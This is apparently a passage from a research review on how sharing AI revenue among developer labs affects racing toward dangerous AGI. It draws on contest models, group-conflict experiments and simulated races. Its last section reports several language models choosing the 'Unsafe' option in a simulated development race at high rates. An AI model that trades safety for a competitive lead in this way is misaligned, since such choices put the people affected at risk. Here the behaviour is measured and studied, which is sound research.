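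The first row consists mostly of assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. The other rows follow from those assumptions. None of the figures is an estimate of what real labs will do or how dangerous their systems will be.

In the scenario, sharing half the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe about as much as a common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months, under which the chance is 47 percent. Sharing the second half lowers it by more than sharing the first. An agreement that leaves part of the prize to the winner could therefore lose more than half of the possible benefit.

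Even full sharing leaves twice as much risk as the common rule, because each lab still ignores two thirds of the danger it adds. In Gan's model, labs could remove both problems by publishing every research finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and any lab's research would speed up all of them, so each would weigh the full danger. If labs delayed publishing or kept some research to themselves, part of the race would return.

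### When only two of the three share

A developer coalition usually leaves some rivals outside. Gan does not model this case, but the same formulas give the direction in which it would change each lab's incentives. Suppose labs A and B pool their winnings and lab C stays out. If either partner wins, A receives a share s of the prize and B receives the rest. The calculation measures each lab's incentive at a point where all three would arrive on the same date. It does not solve for the equilibrium they would reach.

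If A arrives a month earlier, its own chance of winning rises, but half of the increase comes from B. The pair's combined chance rises by only κ × 1/3 × 1/3, or κ ÷ 9. A's gain from the contest, as a proportion of what it already expects to receive, is

(κ × s × Π ÷ 9) ÷ (2 × s × Π ÷ 3 + B)

Without a coalition, A gains 2.5 percent for each month saved. In a coalition with B that splits gains equally, A gains 0.63 percent, a quarter as much. Taking customers from B no longer helps A, which halves the gain, and A keeps only half of what it takes from C, which halves it again.

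| Lab and arrangement | Contest gain per month saved | Hurdle, percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab without a coalition, or C outside it | 2.5 percent | 8.25 |
| A or B, equal split | 0.63 percent | 2.6 |
| A, with 80 percent of the pool | 0.77 percent | 3.1 |
| B, with 20 percent of the pool | 0.36 percent | 1.8 |

Privilege matters much less here than in the group contests without a shared hazard, where the member with the largest share did all the spending. When A's share rises from 50 to 80 percent, its contest gain rises only from 0.63 to 0.77 percent, because it would also lose more in a catastrophe. Even with the whole pool, A would gain just 0.83 percent. The partners' combined gain is also smaller under the 80/20 split than under the equal one. On these assumptions, a privileged member is somewhat more aggressive than its partner but far less aggressive than a lab on its own.

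That changes if the split rewards arriving first. Suppose a member that arrives a year before its partner gets 71 percent of the pool, with smaller leads earning proportionately smaller advantages in the odds. This rule divides the pool according to each member's own chance of winning, and it returns the contest gain to exactly 2.5 percent. If a one-year lead earns 86 percent of the pool, the gain is 4.4 percent and the hurdle is 13.9 percent a month, so the partners have more reason to hurry than they would without a coalition. Speed therefore depends less on how unequal the shares are than on whether a member can increase its share by going faster.

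### What the outsider does

Equal pooling gives A and B a reason to slow down, but C still has its incentive to race. Suppose the partners cut research until they arrive after 30 months, while C still arrives after 18. The partners' combined chance of winning falls from 67 to 45 percent, and the chance of catastrophe under Gan's payoff formula falls from 75 to 59 percent. Each partner's expected payoff is about a third higher than in the race, because survival is more likely. C's expected payoff more than doubles, because C benefits from the extra safety and is also more likely to win.

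Pooling helps the partners keep to this slower pace. At 30 months, the value of another month of delay is a little under 4.5 percent. The hurdle for each pooled partner is about 3.2 percent, so neither wants to speed up. If they had only promised each other to go slowly, without pooling, the hurdle would be about 7.8 percent, and each would gain by breaking the promise.

C might also slow down. At a 12-month lead, its contest gain falls from 2.5 to 2.1 percent, so it has slightly less reason to hurry. Gan finds a similar response when one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule. Its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is only 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

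Rivals do not always respond this way. When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if Π ÷ B is greater than N × (N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. In the three-lab scenario, both quantities equal 3, so a first small slowdown by one lab does not change its rivals' speed. An industry-wide agreement to share half the prize would lower Π ÷ B to 1. Labs would race less overall, but if one then slowed slightly more on its own, the others would speed up.

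A and B could also merge, which would leave fewer labs in the race. In Gan's model, a race between two labs has a hurdle of 5 percent, takes 27.7 months and carries a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With four labs, research reaches the model's upper limit of 95 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. These comparisons assume that each lab's compute stays the same however many rivals it has. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. Splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off.

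Fewer competitors is better in both models, but a coalition that shares compute differs from a merger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings arrival forward, while the effect on the danger reverses at the critical number. Pooling revenue reduces what a lab gains by winning, whereas pooling compute may only make both partners faster.

### A guaranteed share for the follower

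Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when a lab would deploy a dangerous system merely to avoid coming second. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The system is worth V and costs the leader I to deploy. It is safe with probability q, and otherwise causes a loss of D to each player. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

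leader: (1 − S) × q × V − (1 − q) × D − I

follower: S × q × V − (1 − q) × D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so a player prefers leading to following once V exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × q), however large D is. The leader expects a net gain from deploying only once V exceeds (I + (1 − q) × D) ÷ ((1 − S) × q). Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where a player deploys at an expected loss because following would be worse.

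Suppose deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 80 percent, and a catastrophe costs each player 100.

| Follower's share | Leading beats following above | Leader breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 25 percent | 25 | 50 |
| 40 percent | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Giving the follower a quarter share delays deployment but leaves the region just as wide, because the leader also needs a more valuable system to break even. The region closes when the follower's share reaches 40 percent. In general, the share needed to close it is (1 − q) × D ÷ (I + 2 × (1 − q) × D), which approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse. If D were 1,000 instead of 100, the follower would need 49 percent.

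When the prize is split equally, neither player wants to lead, because the leader pays the whole cost of deployment and receives no more than the follower. That might be welcome while a system is unsafe, but it would also discourage deployment of a safe one. A coalition that splits the prize equally would eventually have to share the costs too.

Tan assumes that without an agreement, the follower gets almost nothing, because AGI would let its owner dominate every rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner would completely dominate the losers. They write about states, but their doubt applies to companies too. If customers would keep buying from the follower, it would have a share even without an agreement, and the contested prize would be smaller than Tan supposes.

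Sharing revenue also does little to restrain a lab that thinks its rival is careless. If a lab puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, it expects to prevent a loss of 10 by deploying first, which equals the cost of deployment in the example. The lab would therefore want to lead whatever the system was worth, even if the two had agreed to split the proceeds equally. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the lab most worried about a catastrophe may be in the greatest hurry. Partners who could inspect each other's safety work might reduce that motive more than partners who only share revenue.

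Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, uses the same payoffs to examine labs that pool compute, data and research. Pooling raises the value of each partner's system but does not change the thresholds, so both partners reach them sooner. If two labs have systems worth 10 each and cooperation raises their combined value by 30 percent, each system is worth 13. Both systems then exceed the threshold of 12.5 in the first row of the table, so the labs deploy immediately. If the follower were guaranteed a quarter, the threshold would be 25 and they would still wait. Kapelko proposes funding safety research with a fee on such deals that is high enough to cover the danger they add. The fee backfires if too much of that research also makes systems more capable.

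### Rivals who slow down without an agreement

Tan's result that the size of a catastrophe has no effect depends on each player expecting the other to deploy anyway. Each player then compares leading with following, and both end in deployment. If a lab expected its rival to wait as well, it could also consider the outcome in which neither deploys, and the size of the catastrophe would then affect its choice.

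In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any time. The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm goes above that level, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises at rate u with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate w with its rival's progress. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", which summarises how dangerous it would be to race from the safe level.

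- Below (1 − g) × (u − w), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, which here means keeping their capabilities at the safe level.
- Between that value and (1 − g) × u, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g) × u, pacing is an equilibrium, and a strategy of always racing is not.

If u is 2, w is 1 and g is one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. These results hold when firms react only to the current state of the race. Between the boundaries, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone, because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses its lead and gets only a short period of safety.

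The firms do not share profits in this model, but the payoffs suggest what sharing would do. Two firms that stay level earn the same with or without an equal split, so the split would not change whether they prefer racing together or pacing together. It would reduce what either firm gains by pulling ahead, so it could help firms escape a race that both dislike. It would be much less useful in the lowest range, where both prefer the race.

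Pacing also depends on how soon firms see each other's new models. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide a new model for a fixed time before deployment. A firm that breaks the pace can then build a lead before its rival reacts, so in the middle range firms can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the discount rate of 3 and constant hazard of 0.6 used above, the longest delay that allows pacing is 0.09 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, it is 0.61 units. Above the upper boundary, firms can pace however long the delay is, although a joint race is also possible.

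This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information makes races more dangerous. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent once each team knows its own capability. But their teams choose a safety level only once, and a weak team that knows it is weak takes more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can end the truce. Their model fits coalitions better, because coalition members meet repeatedly and can punish a breach. Access to each other's unreleased models may therefore support restraint among members as much as the division of revenue does.

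### Safety effort and the White House Accord

In Gan's model, labs choose how fast to do research but not how carefully to test. Income from customers does not count towards the payoff, so a lab that could set its own safety level would move all of its customers' compute into safety research. The model avoids this unrealistic result by fixing safety at 5 percent, so it covers only part of aggressive deployment. A sharing rule that slows research could still leave a lab eager to release the finished system before completing its tests, which is the choice Armstrong and colleagues model.

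Gan does vary the safety share from outside, and uses the results to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, labs accept safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. This leaves the racing hurdle at 8.25 percent, so the accord does not slow the race. If audits led every lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, racing labs would put all the rest into research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if the labs also followed a common rule on research. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would offset 26 to 34 percent of the improvement.

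These figures suggest that safety commitments and sharing rules affect the race in different ways. Sharing the prize makes each month of lead less valuable. An audit makes each month of the race less dangerous, so a coalition that adopts only the audit gives its members some reason to go faster. The figures don't measure how well the audits would work.

### How much the assumed danger matters

The benefit of sharing in Gan's model depends heavily on the 75 percent figure. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, partly because of the order of the calculation. If labs already counted all the danger their own research adds, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33 percent without any sharing, and removing the contest would close only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65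 percent of the gap.

Gan also refits the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Sharing the whole prize equally would then cut the risk to about 10 percent, compared with 3.8 percent under the common rule. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first but only 44 percent on average, so by the average measure, labs' neglect of the danger they impose on others becomes the larger problem.

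If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, labs would race even if they shared the entire prize. At 10 percent, another month of delay is worth only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent hurdle that remains under full sharing, so labs would still put more than half their compute into research. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan points out that a figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. The sharing rule therefore matters most to labs that believe the danger is large.

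## Experiments on dividing the winnings in group conflict

In the models of contests and races, each member works out what its share is worth and spends accordingly. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people money, placing them in rival groups and telling them in advance how the winners will divide the prize.

### Privileged and disadvantaged members in Ethiopia

In *Spoils Division Rules Shape Aggression Between Natural Groups*, Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch (2018) ran a contest experiment among three Ethiopian societies whose relations are either peaceful or violent. They wanted to know why people join raids or wars of conquest when each participant takes a large personal risk and much of the benefit goes to the whole group. One hypothesis is that an unequal division of the spoils gives those who profit from it a reason to start a fight, even one that endangers their own group's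 welfare. To test this, they varied how the winners shared the spoils.

When winnings were divided unequally, privileged participants turned to offensive strategies and disadvantaged participants to defensive ones, whether relations between the groups were peaceful or violent. When winnings were divided equally, hostility between the groups raised contributions.

The privileged participants behaved consistently with the group contest models, in which the member with the largest share gains most from another unit of spending. But those models have no term for hostility, so under an equal split they predict the same spending against a friendly group as against a hostile one. A possible explanation, which the experiment does not establish, is that a large personal share is reason enough to attack, so feelings about the other group add little, while under an equal split nobody has a special reason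 to lead, so old grievances matter more.

If companies behaved the same way, good relations with outsiders would not restrain a privileged lab. A coalition with equal shares would have a different problem, because its speed would depend partly on how much its members disliked their rivals.

Hostility does not have this effect everywhere. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (2024) reports contests in Kenya between individuals from communities with a history of conflict (the Luo and the Kikuyu) and from communities with a more peaceful past (the Kamba and the Luhya). Participants spent more against someone from their own community than against an outsider or a stranger, whatever the history between the communities. The difference was clear for defence but not for attack. The contests were one-to-one, so there were no spoils to divide within a group, but they suggest that people may defend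 themselves most against those closest to them, who in a developer coalition would be the other members.

### Attackers and defenders

De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, in *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, separate spending to take something from spending to protect something by having three attackers face three defenders. The two are hard to tell apart in an ordinary contest, where both sides want the same prize. Each person starts a round with 20 units of money and decides how many to put into their group's fighting fund, which is never returned. If the attackers' fund is larger, they take whatever the defenders have left and divide it equally. Otherwise, the attack fails and everyone keeps their own remaining units.

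Suppose each attacker contributes 8 units and each defender 7. The attackers win by 24 to 21 and share the defenders' remaining 39 units, so each attacker ends with 25 and each defender with nothing. If each defender had contributed one more unit, the attack would have failed and all six people would have kept 12.

De Dreu and colleagues did not vary the division, but the same example shows how it could matter. If one attacker took two thirds of the 39 units, that person would end with 38 and the other two with 18.5 each. Either of them could have kept 20 by contributing nothing, so they would have reason to stay out. The attacker with the larger share could not win alone, because one person's 20 units would not beat the defenders' 21. In the basic group contest model, the member with the largest share can spend as much as it likes, so the group can compete without contributions from the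 others. But a lab has limited compute and engineers, so if it takes too large a share, it may lose partners it needs to win.

The experiments had 276 participants in 46 contests. Without any extra rules, attackers won 22.5 percent of rounds. The gaps that De Dreu and colleagues report between behaviour and their predictions imply that attackers contributed about 7.7 units each and defenders about 10.6. They predicted 10.15 units for self-interested attackers and 9.77 for self-interested defenders, and conclude that attackers contributed less than predicted and defenders slightly more. But these predictions appear to be totals for a group of three, because the probabilities they give for each possible contribution imply averages of only about 3.4 units per attacker and 3.3 per defender. If the predictions are group totals, attackers contributed more than twice the predicted amount and defenders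 more than three times.

Attackers lost money on average. Under the basic rules, they ended a round with about 15 units in one experiment and 13.5 in the other, but they would have kept all 20 if none of them had attacked.

Defenders therefore spent more than attackers, so defence in this sense is not restraint. The disadvantaged participants in Ethiopia were also contributing to a contest when they used defensive strategies, so their behaviour does not show that a lab with a small share of the gains would choose defensive deployment.

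### Effort and coordination

An attack can fail because members contribute too little or because they contribute at the wrong time. De Dreu and colleagues tested both explanations. In their first experiment, members could pay to punish others in their own group. The proportion of attackers who contributed nothing fell from 23 to 13 percent, and attackers' spending rose, but they did not win more often. In the second experiment, members of each group decided one after another and could see earlier members' choices. Attackers' success rose from 20 to 35 percent, with no clear change in their total contributions.

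A coalition might therefore attack more effectively without changing its sharing rule if one lab moves first and the others can see what it does. A privileged member is a natural candidate to move first, particularly if it also controls the launch date. But first movers in the experiment were chosen at random, so the results don't show whether a large share makes someone lead better or only makes them more willing to lead.

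De Dreu, Gross and Reddmann (2022), in *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, used the same contest to study insecurity. In some rounds, each attacker faced a 40 percent risk of losing whatever they had not contributed. Money won from the defenders was safe. Attackers' contributions rose from 7.8 to 11 units each, and their success rate almost doubled. Some increase was to be expected, since attackers had less reason to keep money they might lose. But they won more often than the calculation predicted. They also free-rode less and coordinated better, but ended up poorer than attackers whose money was secure.

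A second experiment in the same work divided the risk unequally. In half of the 42 attacker groups, every member faced a 40 percent risk, while in the other half, one member faced 20 percent, one 40 percent and one 60 percent. The groups with unequal risks attacked more. Even the member with a 20 percent risk contributed more than people in the equal groups, although that member had the most to gain from keeping their money. This does not fit a model in which members respond only to their own stakes. It suggests that giving one lab a safer position than its partners, for example by protecting it from liability, would not necessarily make it less willing to join their attack.

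*Offensive unpredictability and defensive tracking in intergroup conflict show sex-differentiated patterns* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier data from 528 adults who had played the game in single-sex groups. Attackers again lost most rounds. Successful attackers tended to vary their contributions more, alternating between large ones and none, while successful defenders adjusted their spending to what the other side had just done. These are correlations, so the patterns may not have caused the success. If they did, an AI coalition that wanted to gain on its rivals would have reason to keep its release plans secret, and its rivals would have reason to watch it closely.

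| Version of the attacker–defender contest | Rounds won by attackers |
|---|---|
| Original experiments, basic rules | 22.5 percent |
| Original experiments, members decide one after another | 35 percent |
| 2022 experiment, attackers' unspent money safe | 39.2 percent |
| 2022 experiment, attackers' unspent money at risk | 75.8 percent |
| Data reanalysed in 2026, groups of women | 18.9 percent |
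| Data reanalysed in 2026, groups of men | 25.9 percent |

Attackers' success rates differed considerably between the original experiments and the 2022 one, even though the rules were similar and attackers spent almost the same amount. The finding that defenders usually win is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage. Attackers won most rounds only when their own unspent money was at risk.

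### Equal, proportional and inverse shares

In theory, coalitions spend far more when they divide the prize in proportion to members' contributions than when they divide it equally. Experiments comparing the two rules also find that members contribute considerably more under proportional sharing, and the presence of a rival group substantially reduces free-riding.

A simple model of trial-and-error learning can reproduce how average behaviour changes over time in such experiments, but not what each individual does. This matters for AI companies because a coalition of two or three labs is too small for unusual behaviour to average out. One member that races for its own reasons can set the pace for everyone, whatever the sharing rule.

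In *Collaborating to Compete*, Amaldoss, Meyer and colleagues examine how profit-sharing affects the resources that firms commit to an alliance. They distinguish three types of alliance, in which the partners perform the same function, develop new products in parallel, or combine different functions. In an earlier version (Amaldoss, Meyer and colleagues, 1999), two alliances compete for a market, and the winning partners divide the profits either equally or in proportion to their investments. The three types differ in how the partners' investments combine to make the joint product more useful, much as additive, best-shot and weakest-link contests differ in how they combine efforts.

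The distinction matters to AI companies that share profits by contribution. If two labs each develop a model and the coalition sells only the better one, a proportional rule might pay the other lab for work that added nothing to the product. If one lab supplies chips and the other supplies a model, the partners first have to agree on how many chips count as a contribution equal to the model.

Sometimes the coalition member who contributes most to a victory gets the smallest share of the prize. For example, a lab that gives its partner its best research strengthens the coalition against outsiders, but the partner may later use that research to take the lab's customers. Experimenters have modelled such cases with an inverse rule, under which a member's share falls as its contribution rises. In theory, members should contribute nothing under this rule and something under an equal split. Participants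 did contribute more under the equal split.

This gives a coalition a second reason to look beyond its formal sharing rule. A contract may give each lab half of the revenue, but the exchange of research may work like an inverse rule. The members would then hold back inputs that their partners could copy, but still contribute freely to advertising or sales. Whether this slowed deployment would depend on which inputs the joint product needed.

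Group members can also differ in their ability to contribute to success, rather than in their shares. Fallucchi, Fatas and colleagues (2018) compared contests between groups of equally able members with contests that included mixed-ability groups. Participants put in more effort when mixed groups took part, contrary to several theoretical predictions, and earned less as a result. Trevisan's model suggested that a strong lab with weak partners might look harmless under an equal split. People in mixed groups were apparently less willing to hold back effort than such models assume.

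In experiments on team competition, unequal resources led richer members to cooperate less with their teammates when there was no rival team, but they cooperated again when there was one. A rival outside the coalition may therefore lead a wealthy lab to contribute work it would otherwise leave to its partners.

### Fighting over a prize already won

Most experiments on sharing rules assume that the winners will respect the division. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), victorious allies could share the prize peacefully or fight each other for it. They were more likely to fight when the peaceful division was unequal.

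The contest model provides a simple reason. Suppose labs A and B have beaten C and now hold a prize of 90. If they fight over it, each spends 22.5 in equilibrium and nets 22.5 on average, so a lab that cares only about money should accept any peaceful share above a quarter. The smaller partner would therefore rather fight than accept 18 from an 80/20 split, but it would accept 27 from a 70/30 split.

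People may well refuse offers that are worth accepting by this calculation, because they find an unequal split unfair or expect to win the fight. They may also spend too much on fighting. If A and B each spent 45 instead of 22.5, both would net nothing on average, so even a very small peaceful share would be better.

The finding implies that, in a coalition without an enforceable contract, giving one lab a larger share can raise aggression towards outsiders only up to a point. The larger share gives that lab more reason to compete, but it also makes a later dispute more likely, and every member puts in less effort beforehand because they expect that dispute.

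### Groups that spend too much

Participants in group contests usually spend more than self-interest would justify. Kiss, Rosa-Garcia and Zhukova (2020), in *Conditional cooperation in group contests*, describe this as a consistent finding, although spending often falls over the rounds. In their own experiment, two groups of four competed over 20 rounds for a prize of 4,000 tokens, which the winners split equally. Each participant had 1,000 tokens a round, but the formula for group contests predicts that a whole group will spend only 250, or about 62 per person.

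Researchers have offered several explanations, with different implications for a sharing rule. If people enjoy winning for its own sake, they gain a private benefit that no division of the money can remove. If they want to earn more than others, a privileged partner may provoke as much competition as an outside rival. If they feel loyal to their group, they will work for it even when an equal split leaves them a small personal return. Some participants may also miscalculate, which would help explain why spending falls with experience.

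All of these except miscalculation could apply to executives as well as students, so an equal split might slow a coalition less than the contest formulas suggest. The formulas are more useful for predicting which of two rules will draw more effort than how much effort either will draw.

Members also respond to each other's contributions. In the experiment by Kiss and colleagues, people who had contributed less than their group's average raised their contribution in the next round 47 percent of the time and lowered it 24 percent of the time. Those who had contributed more than average lowered theirs 45 percent of the time and raised it 35 percent of the time. Some movement towards the average would occur by chance, but the pattern also held in an analysis with many controls.

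One exception was that when a group lost after being outspent, members who had already contributed more than its average raised their contributions again in 57 percent of cases. This differs from the "discouragement effect", in which people give up against a stronger opponent, although here both groups had the same amount at stake. If a coalition's most committed lab reacts to defeat in this way, losing to a rival on one product launch could make it rush the next.

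Punishment within a group can further escalate conflict between groups. Yu and Zheng (2025), in *Revenge or collusion*, cite an experiment by Abbink and co-authors in which spending more than doubled once group members could punish each other. Members of an AI developer coalition could similarly punish a partner that contributes too little by withholding compute or model access. This would reduce free-riding, but the coalition might use the extra effort to race.

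Yu and Zheng instead tested penalties for high spending. A team of four people with 50 tokens each competed against one person with 200, and everyone on the winning side received 100. In some versions, the team's biggest spender lost 20 tokens, and in others each member lost 5 if the team had spent at least as much as its opponent. Each penalty significantly reduced the team's spending. Rewards of the same size for spending less may have been less effective.

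Yu and Zheng present this as a departure from theory, because the penalties do not change what the team spends in their equilibrium calculation. But that calculation covers only small changes in spending. A member who spends slightly less than a teammate avoids the entire 20-token penalty, so a self-interested person would have reason to spend less. The finding may therefore be evidence that people respond to incentives rather than ignore them.

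A developer coalition could similarly reduce the share of whichever member launched first or skipped an agreed test. But the penalties in the experiment applied to spending that everyone could measure, whereas coalition partners may disagree about whether a lab launched early because it cut its tests or because it worked more efficiently.

*Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, a survey by Abbink, reports that participants regularly overspend in contests for a fixed prize, but it describes exceptions. Durham and co-authors let participants divide their resources between fighting and production, and participants tended to put less into fighting than predicted. Carter and Anderton had one player produce and defend, then had another decide whether to attack after seeing the defender's move. Attackers chose the option with the highest payoff in 86 percent of cases, and players did not systematically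 overspend.

In both exceptions, at least one player had a productive use for resources not spent on fighting. A lab is in a similar position when it can use its compute to serve paying customers instead of training the next model. It also has time to observe rivals before acting. These conditions might make labs less wasteful than most experimental groups, though a lab that thinks only the next model matters would not have the same reason to hold back.

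### From participants to companies

Most of these experiments involve small sums. Participants in the original attacker–defender contests received €10 for attending and an average of €3.62 for their performance. Those in Yu and Zheng's experiment earned about $8. People who pay a few cents for the pleasure of winning may still be careful when a company's future is at stake. But large stakes also bring added pressure, and De Dreu and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure led people to attack more, win more often and earn less.

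Each participant also decided individually, whereas a lab's decision passes through managers, lawyers and a board, and may be revised several times. De Dreu and colleagues try to address this difference in the original attacker–defender study by comparing their participants with companies. Attackers succeeded in about 40 percent of 1,637 hostile takeover attempts, in which a buyer persists after the target has refused an offer. But the success rate ranged from 35 percent in two datasets to 53 percent in a third. Success in the game also varied greatly with the rules, so a rough match between the takeover and game success rates is weak evidence that boards and students behave alike.

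Companies choose their partners, while most experiments assign people to groups. Abbink describes a less structured experiment by Smith and co-authors in which participants could attack each other at any time and form groups to pool their strength. The option to form groups had no significant effect on the share of potential earnings that participants kept, but there were few sessions and their outcomes varied widely. The Ethiopian experiment is less artificial, because its participants came from real societies that already had relations with each other. But those societies were ethnic groups, and commercial rivalry may not produce the same feelings.

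The most important difference is that these contests, like the group contest models, have no shared risk of catastrophe. In the race models, a privileged lab had more to lose in a catastrophe, which nearly cancelled the effect of privilege on speed unless members could raise their shares by going faster. The experiment in Ethiopia had no such risk, so its offensive strategies probably overstate how much a fixed large share would speed up a lab that took the danger seriously.

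The 2022 attacker–defender experiment included a risk of destruction, but attackers could escape it by spending more. In an AI race, a lab that goes faster adds to the danger and remains exposed to it. The experiment is a better guide to a lab that expects its rivals to race whatever it does, or one that will run out of money before its next product is ready. Such a lab may see little value in what it would keep by waiting, which puts it in a similar position to the attackers who fought hardest, those whose unspent money was at risk.

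## Simulated AI races with people and language models

Contest experiments measure how much people will spend to win. A lab in an AI race must also decide how much danger to accept to move faster. Researchers have tried to reproduce that choice by asking people, and more recently language models, to play rival companies.

### The rules of the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants as competing companies. In each round, the two players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half, so Unsafe stands for aggressive deployment. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the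 fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The company in front at the end won 100 units, and tied companies split the prize.

A winner or tied winner could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was a fixed maximum multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent in different versions. The rules imply these average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round:

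| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe pays better against either kind of rival. At 60 and 90 percent, a player does best by matching the rival.

Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe choices. A single Unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always plays Safe. If the maximum risk of a setback is 60 percent, that choice carries a 6.7 percent risk and raises average earnings from 59 to 103. If the maximum is 90 percent, average earnings still rise to 99. This may be why the maximum had so little effect.

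### Falling behind and copying

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and based their main analysis on 338 of them, in 172 pairs. On average, participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time after the first round. The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They had expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They had also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they raced.

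The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing how people behaved in the other two, and participants chose Unsafe more often in it. But 69 percent of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

The finding in the title came from a further, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 34 percent higher for each step they were behind. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe 58 percent of the time, being one step behind corresponds to about 65 percent. The rival's last move had a stronger association with the player's choice. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe instead of Safe, the same player would choose Unsafe about 72 percent of the time.

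The evidence for the falling-behind effect is fragile. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, was 4.8 percent, just under the usual limit of 5. It rises to 11.3 percent if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. In the estimates for players who had already chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead, not behind, were more likely to choose it again. The evidence for copying is stronger, but in the analysis the researchers had registered, both effects have p-values slightly above 5 percent.

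The rules also gave losing players a reason to choose Unsafe that had little to do with fear. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could take the higher immediate payment for Unsafe at no risk. A lab that is far behind would not be protected from a catastrophe in this way, but it might race anyway. Under the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the follower races until it catches up, because the danger depends only on how far the leader has advanced.

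For a developer coalition, copying is probably the more important of the two findings. If one member skips a test and its partner skips one in response, a single breach could spread through the coalition even when neither member is behind in the race.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices of seven language models in the two-company race with those of the human participants. Five of the seven were smaller, cheaper models from OpenAI and Google. The table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk, with the players who chose Unsafe most often at the top. The figures for people exclude the first round.

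| Player | 10 percent | 60 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

The other two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, came from Anthropic. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up an average of 33 percent of Opus 5's choices and 22 percent of Sonnet 5's, compared with 56 percent of people's.

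An evolutionary model of the game, in which strategies that earn more become more common, predicts that Unsafe play falls from 98 percent to 2 percent as the maximum rises from 60 to 90. Neither people nor the five language models in the table showed anything like this drop.

GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but its individual races differed from theirs. Pham and colleagues grouped races by the similarity of their first five rounds. People's races appeared in all eleven groups, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three groups and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fit no group. A simulated coalition of copies of one model could therefore leave out the unusually hasty member who sets the pace for the rest.

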